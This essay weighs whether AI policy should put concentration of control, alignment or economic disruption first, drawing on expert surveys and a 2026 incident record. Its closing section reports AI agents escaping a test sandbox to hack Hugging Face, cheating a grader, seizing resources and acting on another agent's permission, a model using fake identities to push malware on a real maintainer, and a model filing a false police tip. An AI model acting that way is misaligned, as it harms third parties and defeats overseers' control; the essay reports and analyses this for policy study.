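# Which AI risk should policy put first: control over powerful AI, alignment or economic disruption?

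## The three concerns and who holds them

AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In his 2022 handbook chapter *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe adds a normative sense, the aim that these arrangements lead to good decisions. He includes the behaviour of companies and professions as well as acts of government. But governments have the least attention to spare, and people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about which danger governments should address first.

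A legislator might have two staff members who understand AI and room for only one AI bill this session. Three groups come to see her, and she finds all of them convincing. The first wants companies to show that their systems follow instructions before they build stronger ones. The second wants limits on what a president, a general or a chief executive can do with systems that do follow instructions. The third wants help for people whose work is disappearing.

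An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) describes an AI agent as software that carries out tasks without constant human supervision. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas people other than the owner can use a closed model only through the owner's service.

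Frontier models match and surpass human experts at hacking, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, an October 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. It also relays a Reuters report of a criminal whose agents broke into more than 100 companies on their own. Agents can also work together in large numbers. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did so when they got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

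### One case for each concern

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend; misalignment is the failure to do so. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 the task of breaking into a simulated network to fetch a piece of data. When its early attempts failed, the model, without being asked to, created fake identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malware. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic's review found the model very hard to turn away from the attack, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) calls alignment an unsolved technical problem, which is hard to dispute.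 The test incident still fell far short of the worst outcome people fear from misalignment, which is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it.

The worry about concentration of control is that a few people, companies or states will command powerful AI without effective checks. This can happen even when the AI obeys. Suppose an official in an interior ministry wants to know which journalists have been talking to the auditors investigating him. He used to need an analyst to pull the phone records, a lawyer to approve the request and a clerk to file it, and any of them could have refused, leaked the story or testified later. With a capable agent, he needs none of them. The agent follows his instructions without error, so passing every alignment test would not protect the journalists. Dafoe points out the same mechanism in remote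 and autonomous weapons, which let commanders carry out orders without going through officers who might object to shooting civilians.

Economic disruption is harm from AI to jobs, wages and the distribution of income, including workers' loss of bargaining power. For example, an accounting firm that used to hire thirty graduates a year to check invoices and draft reports might now hire four to supervise AI agents that do the same work. The agents would be doing what the partners want, and the partners would not have seized any power. Nobody would have lost a job, and the twenty-six graduates no longer hired each year would be hard to count and harder to organise. Layoffs are easier to count, but AI's role in them is still hard to establish. *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), a guest column by a retired engineer in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, puts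 layoffs announced by technology companies at more than 161,000 for the year and concedes that AI did not cause them all. The engineer found the Hugging Face break-in disturbing and remains unpersuaded by most doom scenarios, but sees what happens to millions of ordinary workers as a much less theoretical question.

Better training methods might have stopped Mythos 5. They would not help the journalists or the graduates.

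### What "control" means

The word "control" causes a lot of trouble in this debate, because people use it for three different things.

Control can mean command, that is, who gives an AI its orders. According to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls the concentration of AI in a few companies the real danger. His concern is about command.

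Control can also mean the power to stop or correct a system, which is how computer scientists mostly use the word. Dafoe describes the "control problem" as how to make human intention govern what an advanced AI does, and treats alignment as one aspect of it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, use "AI control" to mean agent security, the measures that keep an agent within bounds.

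Control can also mean state regulation of the people who build AI. MacCarthy and Beier want this kind of control. They ask for legal rules on how companies develop and test models, because the incidents of summer 2026 happened before the models involved were released to the public.

"Keep AI under control" can refer to three separate things: who commands an AI, whether humans can stop it, and whether the law regulates it. A dictator could have sole command of an AI and a reliable way to switch it off, and a strict licensing law for AI companies might not change that. As a policy priority, "control over powerful AI" refers to who commands it. The ability to stop a system belongs with the alignment concern, and regulation is a tool that legislators could use to address any of the three concerns.

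Dafoe expects the question of who commands AI to become harder to separate from the question of whether people can stop it. He argues that political order has always depended on aligning and controlling powerful bodies such as armies, corporations and parties. The existing solutions are patchwork and sometimes fail, leading to military coups or corporate scandals. Aligning and controlling an advanced AI is a similar problem, and he thinks the two problems will compound each other as AI makes certain groups more powerful.

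His account of the field's scope is correspondingly wide. He sorts the extreme risks into four clusters:

- inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism
- war between great powers
- the problems of control, alignment and political order
- the erosion of values through competition, as when rivals in a race cut corners on safety

None of the three concerns has a cluster to itself. Lost wages and dictatorship share one because, on his account, a fall in labour's share of income could weaken the relative equality that underpins democracy.

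In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, Dafoe suggested that how people rank these concerns depends on what they expect AI to be. Someone who expects a single system far more intelligent than any human to arrive soon has reason to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it and on their safety work. Someone who thinks of AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, sees danger in many more scenarios. Many of these involve what Dafoe calls structural risk, where no individual is at fault. For example, the combustion engine led to urban sprawl and climate change, and it is hard to name anyone whose greater caution would have prevented either. Someone with a third view, that many AI systems and services will interact with none dominant, also has reason to broaden the work to include social science and existing institutions.

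Dafoe wants a broad portfolio, and admits that breadth makes setting priorities harder. His advice is sensible for a research field but less useful to someone who can pass only one bill.

### The camps in autumn 2026

By September 2026 the debate had become complicated enough that news outlets were publishing guides to it. The labels below mostly follow one of the fuller guides, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. They are loose, and many people fit two.

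Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible to improve medicine, productivity and living standards. The tech right wants the same speed for nationalist reasons as well, arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China and that regulation could make it fall behind. Its best-known figures include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. Both groups fear delay more than any of the three concerns. Andreessen has argued that fears of mass unemployment are overstated because earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they eliminated. The camp also argues that regulation could itself concentrate power. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that accelerationists accuse safety advocates of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

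Populists worry about jobs and the political power of technology companies. On the right, Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson also worry about child safety and threats to traditional and religious values. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders describes AI as a tool of "oligarchs". He has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on leading AI firms, with the money going into a public wealth fund. He would also permanently ban superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in every domain), a position close to that of safety advocates.

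Safety advocates put catastrophe first, above all human extinction caused by autonomous machines. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is the most famous of them. Effective altruists, whose movement tries to maximise humanity's long-term welfare, fund much of the research. Even safety advocates have mixed reasons for concern. In July, Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) previewed a plan to slow that race. The plan is based on the risk of losing control of AI, the concentration of AI power in countries and companies, massive job loss and governments' need for time to make policy.

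AI ethics researchers focus on harm that AI is already doing. They study biased facial recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the environmental damage from data centres, and they too object to the power of a few technology companies. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models. Some AI ethics researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction. They also dispute who counts as an expert. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Prospect's essay on the September warnings, includes the linguist Emily Bender's objection to how news coverage constructs expertise. The essay itself argues that interviewers believe industry insiders, whatever their views, and ignore critics or set them apart as sceptics.

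The "normal technology" school takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their central claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, long after its development, which gives institutions many chances to step in. They put resilience first, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks that nobody predicted. On labour, Narayanan expects everything to change "yet mostly stay the same" (*AI as Normal Technology*, talk slides).

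The events of summer 2026 were a problem for this view because the agents did their damage during testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and had trusted companies too much to take basic precautions. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, standards for how AI companies organise themselves, and defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would still put any additional money into containing agents before alignment.

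Almost every camp raises concentration of control, but none is organised around it. Zuckerberg calls it the real danger and proposes broad access to AI as the remedy, though he has also signalled that Meta may not openly release its most powerful future models.

The camps do not line up with the parties either, and each party is divided. Trump opposes limits on AI development, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, resists moving quickly. John Thune, who leads the Republicans in the Senate, favours a "light touch" but is helping to write a bipartisan bill with safeguards for the riskiest models. The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin have together sponsored a bill to treat AI systems as products, so that people they harm can bring liability claims. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, demands "decisive action" but has declined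 to commit to specific restrictions. Bannon and Sanders both called for restrictions on AI at the same conference in September. The left-wing press has also taken up the safety warnings, in articles such as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Andreessen and his allies fund political committees that give to both Republicans and Democrats.

### From the extinction statement to September 2026

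The public dispute began in earnest in March 2023, with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Elon Musk signed it, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not.

Two months later, many of the same companies' leaders did sign the extinction statement, a one-sentence call to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but none of Meta's leaders.

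The sentence doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so someone who fears a misaligned system and someone who fears a terrorist with an obedient one could both sign it. It also compares AI with nuclear war but not with unemployment or surveillance, so it doesn't help with the legislator's choice. The press release does call it crucial to address the harms people already feel, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks.

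The backlash came the same year, when Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that listed existential risk, "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. In June 2024, after the very public departure of the head of the OpenAI team charged with limiting harm from advanced AI, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that everyone claimed to support "AI safety" but that the term's meaning depended on the speaker. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured regulation for powerful models, but by mid-2025 he was arguing that progress would be gradual and manageable.

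On 8 September 2026, some weeks after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023 because the models of that time could not work coherently as autonomous agents.

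Washington was less receptive. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest of the month by the law firm Fladgate. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the safety warnings were a "hoax", and later that month met the heads of the AI companies at the White House. Meta stood apart, as it had in 2023. Zuckerberg argued that the companies already have strong reasons of their own to move at a safe pace.

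## What it means to put one risk first

"Alignment should come first" can mean at least five things, and so can the same sentence about jobs or about who commands AI.

Someone who wants policy to put one risk first might want that risk to get more money or more attention, such as hearings, speeches and the time of the few staff members who understand it. She might want policymakers to address it earlier, without thinking it matters more than the others. She might want reducing it to take priority whenever that conflicts with another aim. Or she might want it to have absolute precedence, which philosophers call lexical priority because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only when the first letters are the same. If alignment had absolute precedence, as some people claim it does, no rise in wages could justify even a tiny increase in the risk of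 misalignment.

One person can rank the three concerns differently under each meaning. The legislator with room for one AI bill also holds hearings and votes on budgets and other people's bills. Suppose she gives most of her hearings to concentration of control, because her colleagues have barely thought about it. She votes the most money for economic disruption, because wage insurance for a hundred thousand people costs billions and an office that tests AI models costs far less. She wants the alignment rules passed earliest, because developers will start training their next models this winter, while the job losses will come over years. Then a colleague proposes a safety law that would let a single official take over any frontier model in an emergency, without going to court. She votes against it, putting concentration of control ahead of alignment in that conflict. She gives none of the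 three absolute precedence, because she would accept a tiny extra risk of any of them for a large enough gain elsewhere.

This is all consistent, and if a journalist asked her which risk she puts first, she could honestly name any of the three. Two people can therefore argue about priorities while wanting the same laws, if one means the risk to address soonest and the other means the risk to spend the most on. They really disagree when they would vote differently on the same bill. Her single bill is a hard test because she can no longer give the hearings to one concern and the money to another.

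### Criteria for ranking risks

Probability and severity are the two obvious criteria for ranking risks. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, a manager multiplies each risk's likelihood by its impact and allocates effort in proportion to this expected harm, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). A 10% chance of losing $50 billion would rank equally with a 50% chance of losing $10 billion.

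Reversibility is a third criterion. An accountant who loses her job may find another within two years, but a country may be unable to remove a ruler who has used AI to entrench himself. How far policy can reduce a risk and how neglected the risk is also matter. Neglect counts because early efforts usually achieve the most. The first team to test a model for a dangerous ability may find serious flaws, while the tenth will mostly find the same ones.

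For a legislator the thing to be ranked is a measure, since she votes on measures and not on risks. The simplest formula for what a measure is worth is:

value of a measure = reduction in probability × harm avoided

Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of killing a million people and another has a 5% chance of killing the same number. The first has four times the expected harm. But the best law yet drafted against it would lower the chance only to 19%, saving 10,000 lives on average, while the best law against the second would lower the chance to 2%, saving 30,000. If the two laws cost the same, a legislator should pass the second. Spending in proportion to expected harm, as ISO 31000 advises, would put four times as much money into the risk that she can reduce less.

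Reversibility fits into the formula as part of the harm, because a harm that lasts thirty years is worse than the same harm lasting two. Neglect fits in too, because it affects how much a further measure will reduce the probability.

The formula leaves out measures that make a harm milder without making it less likely. When an accounting firm hires four graduates where it used to hire thirty, wage insurance makes the loss easier to bear but doesn't prevent it. Counting such a measure requires comparing the expected harm with and without it. This matters most for economic disruption, where much of what governments can do is soften losses.

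### How 272 experts rated the risks

The largest attempt to put numbers on these criteria is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. Each had worked for at least two years in a relevant job or made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of the full group, 214 completed all three rounds.

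The researchers took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. Eighty said they knew about power centralisation, 125 about misalignment, and 66 about inequality and unemployment.

For each risk, every expert had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was to occur between 2025 and 2030. An expert who was fairly relaxed about a risk might put 60 points on "minor", 35 on "substantial" and 5 on "catastrophic". The full scale, which MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published, covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them matter most here:

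| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
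| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were asked to rate it by the most severe, so a harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the bottom row in any column. The researchers raised the threshold for financial catastrophe after a pilot test, which left a gap in the scale between $10 billion and $100 billion. They found that some AI-related risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

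The experts did this exercise twice. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept this second description short, and they accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

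Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could do mass harm. Next were weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and power centralisation at 18.0%. With mitigations, the estimates for all 24 risks fell but stayed at 5% or more. Five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

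Saeri and colleagues note that many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. If the numbers are even roughly right, that is a strong reason to do more about AI in general. But 18 of the 24 risks cross that threshold, so it doesn't help a legislator choose which to put first.

### Three rankings from one set of numbers

The study has a category close to each of the three concerns: power centralisation for concentration of control, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" for misalignment, and inequality and unemployment for economic disruption.

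With mitigations, power centralisation fell from 18.0% to 11%. Misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%, so it started at about 17%. Inequality and unemployment ended at 11%, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the risk fell. Saeri and colleagues list the risks with the largest falls, and the smallest fall on that list is the 8 points for misalignment. Inequality and unemployment is not on the list, so its starting figure was between 11% and about 19%.

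| Concern | Business as usual | With mitigations | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of control | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 points |
| Economic disruption | between 11% and about 19% | 11% | up to about 8 points |

The order of the three risks depends on the measure used to rank them, and misalignment's place changes the most. Ranking by the starting figure puts concentration of control one point above misalignment, while economic disruption could rank anywhere. Ranking by the risk that remains puts misalignment last, behind concentration of control and economic disruption, which tie at 11%. Ranking by how far the risk falls puts misalignment first, or at least tied for first with economic disruption.

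The formula is a reason to prefer the ranking by fall, since a fall is a reduction in probability, and that ranking gives a modest argument for alignment. Saeri and colleagues are careful about this inference because a large fall can have several causes. The experts may think that policy works well on that risk, or that mitigations are already under way, in which case one more bill would add less. The risk may also have started from a higher probability, which left more room for a fall. This last explanation doesn't account for the gap between misalignment and power centralisation, because power centralisation started higher and still fell less. The probability of misalignment fell by nearly half, and that of power centralisation by about two fifths.

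The ranking by remaining risk identifies where the usual practical measures are not enough. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative team's own summary, one panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations building AI are also the best placed to collect its benefits, and technical fixes do little to change that. Another panellist similarly said that inequality was entrenched long before AI, and that AI could worsen it by destroying jobs while enriching the owners of the systems.

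Saeri and colleagues conclude that the risks which persist for such reasons need competition policy, labour protections and governance, and that developers' safety teams can't resolve them. That seems right, but it also makes the 11% harder to interpret. A high remaining risk might mean that nothing works, or that the experts mostly pictured technical safeguards when they read "pragmatic mitigations". In the second case, the figure is little evidence of what a good competition law or a wage insurance scheme would achieve.

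All these gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, so a one-point lead is no basis for choosing a bill. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation under business as usual runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes the 17% for misalignment and most of the possible range for inequality and unemployment.

### Problems with the ranking

The study's categories don't match the three concerns very well. Its full name for power centralisation is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and the definition includes increased inequality in society. An expert who thought a coup impossible but expected AI to make a few shareholders enormously rich could have given it a high rating. At least one expert was thinking along those lines. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* relays their comment that the ten largest companies'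 share of the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, had roughly quadrupled in five years to about 38%. That figure describes the stock market and bears only indirectly on who commands powerful AI. An unknown part of the 18% therefore belongs with economic disruption.

Misalignment has the opposite problem, because other categories cover part of it. "Dangerous capabilities", which had the highest figure in the study, covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. An expert worried about a deceptive AI that could design weapons might have counted that risk there. "Competitive dynamics", at 16.6%, covers developers who race one another and release unsafe systems, which is also much of what people in the alignment camp fear. The 17% for misalignment therefore probably understates concern about it. Adding the categories together would not fix this, because the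 same catastrophe could count in several of them.

The severity scale causes a bigger distortion because it labels a $100 billion loss, a million deaths and the end of humanity all as "catastrophic". The formula multiplies the reduction in probability by the harm avoided, so anyone who compares only the three reductions in probability is assuming that the three catastrophes would be equally bad.

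Job losses move up the scale quickly. PPC Land also reports a panellist's comment that if 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each are out of work for a year, the damage exceeds $1 million, whatever the rest of society gains. Their combined loss is actually $10 million, which counts as "substantial". If two million people on that salary lost a year's work, the loss would reach $100 billion and count as catastrophic. Such a loss would be terrible, but few people would rank it with a million deaths, and a bad recession in one large country can cost more.

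This disadvantages concentration of control most. The column for democratic norms rates an authoritarian takeover as only "severe" and reserves "catastrophic" for a global collapse of democracy or locked-in authoritarian rule. An AI-enabled coup in one country, in which a small group uses AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need, might therefore not count towards the 18% unless it killed a million people or cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across columns, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in could be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

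If a misalignment catastrophe were on average ten times as bad as an economic one, reducing the risk of misalignment catastrophe by 8 points would matter as much as reducing the risk of economic catastrophe by 80. The same reasoning applies to authoritarian lock-in. The scale therefore overstates the relative importance of economic disruption, which should rank lower for a reader who gives more weight to deaths or lost freedom than to money.

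The percentages are also averages of opinion, which Saeri and colleagues describe as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies. The mean for misalignment would be about 17% if all 125 experts had said 17%, but also if 21 had been certain of a catastrophe and the other 104 certain that none would occur. The real answers were less extreme, but the experts differed sharply in how many points they gave to catastrophe, and misalignment and power centralisation were among the risks they disagreed about most. Unlike cybercrime, neither of these risks has past cases on which to base an estimate.

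The experts chose which risks to rate, so each category had a different set of raters, and people who study a danger may well worry about it more than others do. Using specialists probably raised the estimates too, since research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a proven record of accurate forecasts do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though one of them defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths.

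One part of the study avoids the problem of different raters, because all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralisation second with 23.5%. Neither misalignment nor inequality and unemployment made the top five. This result is better evidence for worry about concentrated power than the one-point lead in the severity ratings, although the overlap with inequality affects it too.

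The ratings also stop at 2030, so they exclude a catastrophe that an expert expects in 2033. The experts gave their last answers in November 2025, more than half a year before the Hugging Face break-in and the Mythos 5 test. Some might now answer differently about misalignment and what practical measures can do against it.

Saeri and colleagues rank dangers rather than measures to address them. They acknowledge that they didn't ask which mitigations would work, what those would cost or how tractable each risk is. For anyone writing a bill, this is the study's largest omission, though the two scenarios give a hint about tractability.

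### A European panel

An earlier and much smaller study shows how much the answer depends on the question. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that aims to bring out disagreement instead of settling it. They wrote to 203 experts on European AI policy in the spring of 2024, and 29 took part over two rounds. The 22 who answered the first round were mostly academics, people from think tanks and campaign groups, and officials or politicians from the EU institutions, with two from industry.

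The 22 respondents could choose up to three risks from a list of eight as the most prominent. Twelve (55%) chose the concentration of power in AI companies, seven (32%) chose job displacement, unemployment and inequality, and five (23%) chose the safety and security of advanced AI systems. Disinformation and discrimination also ranked above job displacement.

Much of the gap between the 55% in the European study and the 23.5% for power centralisation in the larger study comes from the length of the lists. If people picked three items at random, any given item would be chosen 37.5% of the time from a list of eight, but 12.5% of the time from a list of 24. Measured against chance, power centralisation did better in the larger study, at nearly double the random rate, compared with about one and a half times in Europe. The European question was also about risks to democratic societies, which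 makes answers about power more likely, and the option named only companies, so it didn't cover worries about presidents and generals. With 22 people in the European study, the gap between jobs and safety was two votes.

Still, two panels with different members and different lists both put concentration of power above job losses and misalignment when they picked their main worries. Their agreement is some evidence for that ranking, even if neither panel represents experts in general.

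Europeans' priorities changed when they were asked about remedies instead of risks. Ojanen and colleagues asked the same people to rank five aspects of AI governance, with 1 as the most important. Making advanced models safe, through evaluations and restrictions on development, had an average rank of 3.0, and tackling the concentration of power, through antitrust and open-source policies, had 3.05. The two were nearly tied, whereas one of the corresponding risks had led the other by more than two to one. The list included no measure for jobs, so respondents could not prioritize economic disruption.

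Respondents found the ranking questions hard, and the researchers dropped that format in the second round, so the tie is weak evidence. But a tie is what we would expect if people can worry more about one risk without being more hopeful about the measures against it. In the second round, the panel strongly supported tougher antitrust enforcement against dominant technology companies, with an average rating of 4.32 out of 5. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up.

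## The case for alignment first

The legislator's first visitors want companies to show that their systems follow instructions before they build stronger ones. Their case for going first has four premises:

1. AI may soon be so capable that nobody could undo a serious failure.
2. Present methods do not reliably align it.
3. If alignment fails, good rules on power and work fail with it.
4. Policy can reduce the risk.

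The distinctive argument for putting alignment first is that all the other rules depend on it. People who worry about dictatorship or unemployment can also argue that their danger is close, hard to undo and worth a law. Holden Karnofsky makes the claim about alignment almost in passing in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, an overview of how advanced AI could change the long-run future. He puts misaligned AI at the top of his list and remarks that the remaining issues "seem irrelevant if this happens", where "this" means that AI systems gain control of the world and determine what happens in it instead of humans. The remaining issues include which countries lead in AI and whether people have a safety net when it takes their work. If AI systems took control, there would be no president with power for a law to limit and no government to pay for wage insurance.

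Karnofsky thinks this is likely by default if developers build very powerful AI with today's training methods. These methods rely largely on trial and error, and developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. Suppose a company trains a model to write audit reports and rewards it whenever reviewers approve one. Even good reviewers will approve some reports that look right but are wrong, and the company will then have unintentionally rewarded the model for fooling them.

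### Could a failure become irreversible?

One measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete on its own, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models beat that trend as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tracks what AI can do, found a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows nearly threefold in a year, compared with almost sixfold at 4.7 months and more than sevenfold at 4.2 months.

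But the ability to do a long task doesn't make a model unstoppable. The institute itself warned that its tests don't show how models would perform against well-defended companies.

The worry about irreversibility is tied to AI's growing role in building AI. The institute's leaders set out this worry in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, they wrote that Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

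Trouble could begin well before AI does all the research. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to rely on other AI systems to check the work. Flaws those systems miss can end up in the next generation of models, and could spread through several generations before anyone notices.

The letter concludes that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though its writers remain "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They have good reason to be uncertain. Much of the data comes from the companies, which have found no fully autonomous research so far. Progress could also be slowed by a shortage of chips or training data, or by the models' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results.

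If AI progress speeds up, all three risks become more urgent, not just misalignment. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews in which AI researchers said progress could become two to twenty times faster, and points out that this would also leave less time to deal with job losses and authoritarian misuse. Karnofsky adds that if AI packs centuries of technological progress into a few months, whoever is a few months ahead could become enormously more powerful than everyone else. The prospect of faster progress is therefore not enough to justify putting alignment first. That also requires evidence that AI systems won't do as they are told.

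### The incidents of 2026

There is now a good deal of such evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using isolated environments and fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents escaped, broke into Hugging Face, obtained a limited amount of private data and took over part of OpenAI's research systems. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI under control, investigated independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July.

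The agents were trying to pass a test, and most had already found the right answers by cheating. They carried on for days because they had read that the grader would require more. OpenAI's grader didn't require more, and the break-in added nothing to their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded similar cheating and left the agents unlikely to give up. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from a set of 198 that no model had solved.

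Some details are more worrying than the break-in itself. One agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent, which had no authority either, gave it permission. Others dropped their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. Writers on misalignment had long predicted something like this, arguing that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

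Anthropic's incidents that summer are easier to explain without misalignment, because the models were acting on false information rather than defying instructions. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they attacked real targets as if those targets were part of the exercise.

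That excuse doesn't work for Mythos 5, the model that pressed a real software maintainer to accept malware in the UK institute's test. The institute later gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then continue, or wrongly conclude that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one, though a model that was only confused should have made both mistakes. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

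Most failures are much smaller. In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, while testing itself on randomly chosen websites, had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked it as spam. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that most of the unintended actions in the same disclosure were what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. But Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and the company didn't find it until 28 September or tell the police until 7 October (AFP, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). A developer that takes ten weeks to notice a clumsy failure on a public website could easily miss a subtle one.

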